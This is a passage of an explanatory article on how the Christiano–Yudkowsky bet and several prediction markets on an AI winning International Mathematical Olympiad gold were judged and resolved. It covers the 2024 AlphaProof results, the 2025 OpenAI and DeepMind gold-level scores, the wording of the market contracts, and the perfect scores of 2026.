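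"Built before the IMO" meant that the software was written, that the cluster physically existed, and that someone had chosen the program and settings for the attempt. The cluster condition deals with the objection that van Doorn had conceded, because a company can't get credit for machines it might have bought. A company also couldn't make a hundred 4.5-hour attempts and report the best one. It could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches within a single attempt and use an automated rule to pick the most promising. If the attempt came within a week of the contest, Christiano would give the company the benefit of the doubt about later adjustments unless there was a clear sign of them.

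| Christiano's condition | What happened in 2024 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold, with no partial credit | Four complete solutions, when a cutoff of 29 required five | No |
| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Up to three days for problems 1, 2 and 6 | No |
| Proofs in any formal system or in ordinary language | Lean and AlphaGeometry 2's own language | Yes |
| A translation that gives a human no meaningful help | Experts translated by hand and left the answers blank | Probably |
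| The AI finds any answer the problem asks for | Gemini suggested candidates, and AlphaProof proved the right ones | Yes |
| Software, settings and cluster in place beforehand | DeepMind trained AlphaProof in the weeks before the contest | Probably |
| No adjustment after seeing the problems | AlphaProof trained itself on variants, and the team gave problem 3 an extra day | Unclear |

Either of the two clear failures was enough to rule out a win. Even if AlphaProof had used the extra day on problem 3 to earn the point it needed for 29, that could not have changed this, because Christiano gave no partial credit.

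The last row depends on whether a person or an automated rule makes the adjustment. Christiano was worried about people changing a system after an unsuccessful attempt, but he allowed automated rules. AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning seems to be allowed, because DeepMind built it in beforehand. The decision to let problem 3 run longer is harder to defend, because people made it after seeing how the search was going.

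In the same comment, Christiano addressed the mismatch with Yudkowsky's wording. He said they obviously had not meant to allow any past paper at any time, and that he would have given that a much higher probability. He said allowing attempts on the 2025 paper until the end of that year would have been acceptable but messier, and he thought he would have raised his probability from 8% to 10%. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on such an attempt, Christiano wrote, "I don't love it but it's not crazy".

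### The hardest problem of 2024

Christiano's separate forecast, which gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, came closer to causing a real dispute. In 2024, his rule for identifying the hardest problem selected problem 3, a combinatorics problem that AlphaProof failed to solve, so the event did not happen.

If the rule had named problem 6, or the problem that the fewest contestants solved, AlphaProof would have had a strong claim to have met it. The time limit might not have kept Christiano's forecast from being wrong, because his summary of the bet applied the Grand Challenge's time controls to the gold medal but required only that an AI built before the contest be "able to solve" the hardest problem. Forecasters would then have had to argue about whether three days was too long under a rule with no stated limit.

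The exception for combinatorics reflects Christiano's doubts about what a machine could do. In his 2025 comment on Manifold, he recalled worrying mainly that a traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year with a cutoff of 28 or less. He had thought an AI was more likely to manage problems 1 and 4, geometry, three-variable inequalities, functional equations and equations in whole numbers. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, ad hoc combinatorics.

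He called this "a pretty good match" for the 2024 result and estimated that such abilities are enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. A trader on Manifold remarked that DeepMind had arguably been lucky that Problem 6 was a functional equation. If it had been a combinatorics problem, AlphaProof might well have solved only two problems, which would have made its combined score with AlphaGeometry 2 21 points.

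## The 2025 gold-level results and how the bet and the markets were settled

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-level score on the 2025 problems with systems that read and wrote ordinary language. Each system solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, which gave it 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold that year. Nobody had to translate the problems, and both companies said they had kept to the two sessions of 4.5 hours, so the two main objections to the 2024 result no longer applied.

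### Who marked the proofs

OpenAI announced its result first. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) recorded the announcement on 19 July. In the announcement, the researcher Alexander Wei described an experimental reasoning model that worked without tools or Internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on the scores. The model gave no solution to problem 6, and Wei said it "knew" it didn't have a correct one.

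Google DeepMind followed two days later. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a system that explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. The team gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. IMO coordinators marked its answers by the criteria they use for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. The IMO checked only the answers, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how the system ran and how long it took.

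The marking mattered because neither company had a point to spare. Losing one point on any of the five proofs would have reduced the total to 34, below gold. OpenAI's proofs were terse and oddly phrased, and one sceptical commenter thought a fairer set of judges might have marked them just below the threshold. Google's score isn't open to this doubt, so the bet never depended on OpenAI's markers.

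The mathematician Terence Tao had a broader objection. He listed changes to the contest that would greatly help students, such as giving them several days, rewriting the problems for them, letting the team work together, or letting a team withdraw silently if nobody succeeded. He declined to comment on any AI result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. The extra days and rewritten problems fit the 2024 attempt well. Teamwork and silent withdrawal are more relevant to 2025, because Google's system worked on several solutions at once and a company that failed could have kept quiet.

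These are good reasons not to equate a machine's 35 points with a student's. They matter less for the bet, because Christiano allowed a system to divide its computing power among many approaches, and one success by any company was enough.

OpenAI's timing also drew complaints. A coordinator for problem 6 said the Jury and coordinators generally felt the announcement was "rude and inappropriate" because it took attention from the students. By one account, the companies that cooperated with the IMO had agreed on 16 July to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI wasn't among them. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a member of the IMO's board had asked only that the company wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. He also said OpenAI had earlier declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest, and that nobody had offered it a natural-language version. Willison recorded a statement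 by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that his company had respected the board's original request and announced once it had permission.

### Christiano concedes the bet

The bet's Manifold market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A commenter on Christiano's original post thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market later resolved YES, and Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded. Only one of the two men had to acknowledge this for the market to resolve, so Yudkowsky didn't have to rule under his own, looser wording. He gained the one bit of credit Christiano had promised.

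The decision was easy under the clarification Christiano had posted shortly before the contest. There were five complete solutions, the companies reported keeping to contest time limits, and both announcements came within days of the exam. His conditions also allowed companies to grade their own solutions.

Traders had been much less sure. The price was about 69% in July 2024, after DeepMind's silver-level result, and later reached about 85%. Shortly before the contest, Manifold showed 45%. People who followed the market recalled odds of about 40% and 26% just before OpenAI's news, and one of them said the odds fell late because there was no sign that any company was trying.

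Poor results on another contest had also given traders a reason to doubt language models. In spring 2025 the leading models scored under 5% on the USAMO, the American national olympiad, which also asks for proofs. One trader on Manifold explained that the models had learned to take shortcuts because companies had trained them mostly on problems with short answers. The same trader thought systems like AlphaProof were best for proofs. Another pointed out that Gemini 2.5 had scored about 25%, but a sceptic noted that it was tested two weeks after the exam and suspected that the delay had helped it.

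Traders could see only the models that companies had released or described. Wei, who worked on the winning system, was even further off in 2021, when his doctoral adviser had him forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a much easier set of problems.

The 2025 result favoured Christiano's separate forecast about the hardest problem. Under his rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and neither exception applied. Neither company solved it, so the gold committed him to only the smaller of the updates he had promised.

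### Did a public model have to win?

According to the companies, both results met the time limits and the one-month deadline of the Manifold market on a 2025 gold. A trader had asked beforehand whether the AI would get only one attempt at each problem, as students do. Another replied that the number of attempts shouldn't matter for formal proofs, and that nobody would want to mark ten versions of an ordinary proof. Both companies' models submitted a single proof for each problem they solved.

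A separate market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required a model that some people outside its developer could use before the contest. The creator resolved it NO on 29 July, citing an evaluation by MathArena, a group that tests models on recent competitions, in which no public model came close to gold.

A trader objected that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had just reported solving five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest. In Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, the method is a series of prompts that make a model check its solutions and refine them. It later achieved the same result with Grok-4 and GPT-5. The improvement is large. Taking the best of 32 candidate solutions, without the pipeline, gave these scores:

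| Model | Accuracy without the pipeline | Approximate points out of 42 | Problems solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 13 | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 9 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 16 | 5 of 6 |

The market's creator rejected the objection on Manifold. He said the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times, and that anyone who knew the solutions could nudge a model towards them, even without meaning to. In the extreme case, a prompt could contain all six solutions and ask the model to repeat them. The market was meant to keep information about the problems from reaching the AI, so its creator had good reason to distrust prompts written after the contest.

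Still, the written question asked whether members of the public could use a model to produce winning solutions "once the problems are posted online". On that wording, the YES holders had a serious argument. The creator also resolved the market only nine days after the contest's scheduled end, which left little time for people to try other prompts. Huang and Yang's pipeline works with three models, which makes it less likely that they merely tuned it to one, but it could still include hints that suit those particular problems.

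The creator proposed a better test, using the exact same prompts and models on the 2026 problems. If they also won gold or nearly won it, he would admit his error and pay every YES bettor twice what they would have won.

The rules of Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* were more favourable to the pipeline. A model could qualify either under the contest's time limits or through "equivalent performance" on the problems after their release, and a model described in detail in a public paper counted. Traders at one point gave the market only a 6% chance of resolving yes. Under these rules, the dispute would be less about when somebody wrote the prompts and more about whether a model with a new pipeline still counts as the model that existed before the contest.

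### Contracts that depended on a prize

Traders could also bet real money on an AI gold, but some contracts with such titles depended on a much narrower event. According to its summary, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* on Kalshi, an exchange for event contracts, would resolve Yes if an AI won the gold medal before 1 January 2026. People had traded about $88,000 on it, and Yes cost 30 cents before the contest.

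Under the full terms, set out in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, the market pays only if somebody has won the IMO Grand Challenge or the grand prize of the AIMO Prize. *IMOAI* names as its sources the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. The $5 million grand prize is for the first "publicly-shared" model capable of IMO gold, according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute.

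OpenAI's and Google's results met neither condition. Both systems were private and wrote in ordinary language instead of Lean, which the Grand Challenge requires. The full terms therefore pointed to No, though a trader who had read only the summary could reasonably have expected Yes.

Polymarket's contract for 2025 had the same problem in a single paragraph. It began with "any AI gets a gold medal" but then required one of two resolution sources, the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, to show that an AI had won. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. In the most recent trades it shows, No cost up to 99.9 cents and Yes about 0.1 cents, so traders were almost certain the market would resolve No.

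Someone holding Yes could have argued that a gold-level score, marked by IMO coordinators, satisfied the opening sentence. But no AI had won an actual medal, and it is hard to ignore the named sources because the last sentence specifies exactly what they must show. Since the Grand Challenge never had official rules, the AIMO Prize was the more realistic way to get a Yes resolution.

An earlier Polymarket contract was clearer. Struct's *Will an AI win the 5 million AI Math Olympiad Prize* depended only on whether anyone was awarded the prize by 31 July 2024, which could be confirmed by an announcement from the prize, XTX Markets or the IMO, so DeepMind's silver-level result that month plainly didn't count.

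These rules probably explain a gap that puzzled traders in 2025. One trader noted on Manifold that real-money markets put the chance of gold at about 30%, while Manifold put it at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money markets were about an open-source AI. Both prices could be reasonable if an AI was likely to win gold but its developer was unlikely to release it.

### How much the gold showed

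Epoch AI argued that, given that year's problems, the gold revealed little about new abilities. It relied on difficulty ratings by the olympiad coach Evan Chen, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

| 2025 problem | Subject | Rating | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by a long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved much as people do |
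| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Unsolved |

The 2025 IMO had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO had included five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems had received a 50. In May 2025, Google had already reported that Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, but the new systems had no chance to match that in 2025 because no problem was rated between 25 and 50.

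Problem 3 was the hardest one the systems solved, and it shows what Epoch AI meant by doing the obvious thing. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers for which

f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

for all positive integers a and b. Setting b = a shows that f(a) divides aᵃ. After some further work, the solver finds that unless f(n) = n for every n, f(r) must be 1 for every odd prime r.

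Suppose an odd prime r divides some value f(n). Setting a = n and b = r, r must then divide rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r divides rⁿ. Every value of f is therefore a power of 2. The rest of the proof shows that f(n) never exceeds 4n and that some function reaches this limit. OpenAI's proof took this standard approach.

Problem 1, the easiest for people, involves lines covering a triangle of points. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this. No language model found the right answer to problem 6.

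Epoch AI did think the gold showed an advance in reliability, since the models had produced five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission for each. This seems a significant concession, because a bet on gold is largely a bet on reliability. A model that can sometimes solve each problem may still be far from winning gold. If it has a 70% chance of solving each of five problems independently, it solves all five only 17% of the time, compared with 77% if its chance on each is 95%.

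Some commenters thought the gold had been obvious in advance to anyone paying attention. Others replied that many people had not expected it so soon, citing the market price of around 40%. The type of system was also a surprise. Before the contest, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly by laboriously solving five or six suitable problems, but the systems that won gold were language models writing ordinary proofs. A model from the company Harmonic also solved the same five problems, using formal proofs.

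OpenAI's Brown said the model was not built specifically for the IMO and used new general techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. A sceptic replied that mathematical proofs are a poor test of such techniques, because anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check it. On this view, the gold couldn't show that the techniques would work where no such check exists.

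Shortly before the contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. This fits his 8% forecast for gold quite well, since an 8% event falls in roughly the top tenth of outcomes. He also admitted that he had probably overestimated the difficulty of problems in his own field, and that wanting to stay consistent with his first guess had pushed his final number down.

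Language models reached gold level, rather than the traditional theorem prover he had worried about, and they did so in a year when gold required five solutions. Neither model solved problem 6, so the contest did not disprove his doubts about hard combinatorics.

The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), called the gold "immensely impressive" but warned that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on a problem, while good research takes months or years. He did not see an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon, though he said some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026.

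### Perfect scores in 2026

AI systems solved all six problems at the next IMO, in Shanghai. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored a perfect 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. These systems would have solved whichever problem Christiano's rule selected, but a year after his forecast expired.

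The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). RedNote said the rules forbade human intervention and that IMO organisers graded the solutions. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, separately gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points.

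Yet Polymarket's contract on an AI gold in 2026 cost only 57 cents in late July, according to Orrery's price-tracking page, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* The contract repeated the 2025 wording, including the two named sources, so a perfect score could satisfy its title but not its final condition.

RedNote had said it would open-source its model "in the near future". A release after the contest would come too late for the Grand Challenge, but it might have given traders some hope of the AIMO Prize, which requires a publicly shared model. The price is also weak evidence of what people believed, because hardly anyone was trading. Orrery showed a volume of about $60 in July. In April, when the price was 78 cents, Orrery listed only about $2,600 in available orders and warned that small orders could move the price.

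By August, Yes was trading at between 15% and 22% on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*. The price had fallen since April even though AI had gone from gold-level to perfect scores, so the remaining traders were probably betting on whether the resolution sources would confirm a win rather than on AI's mathematical ability.
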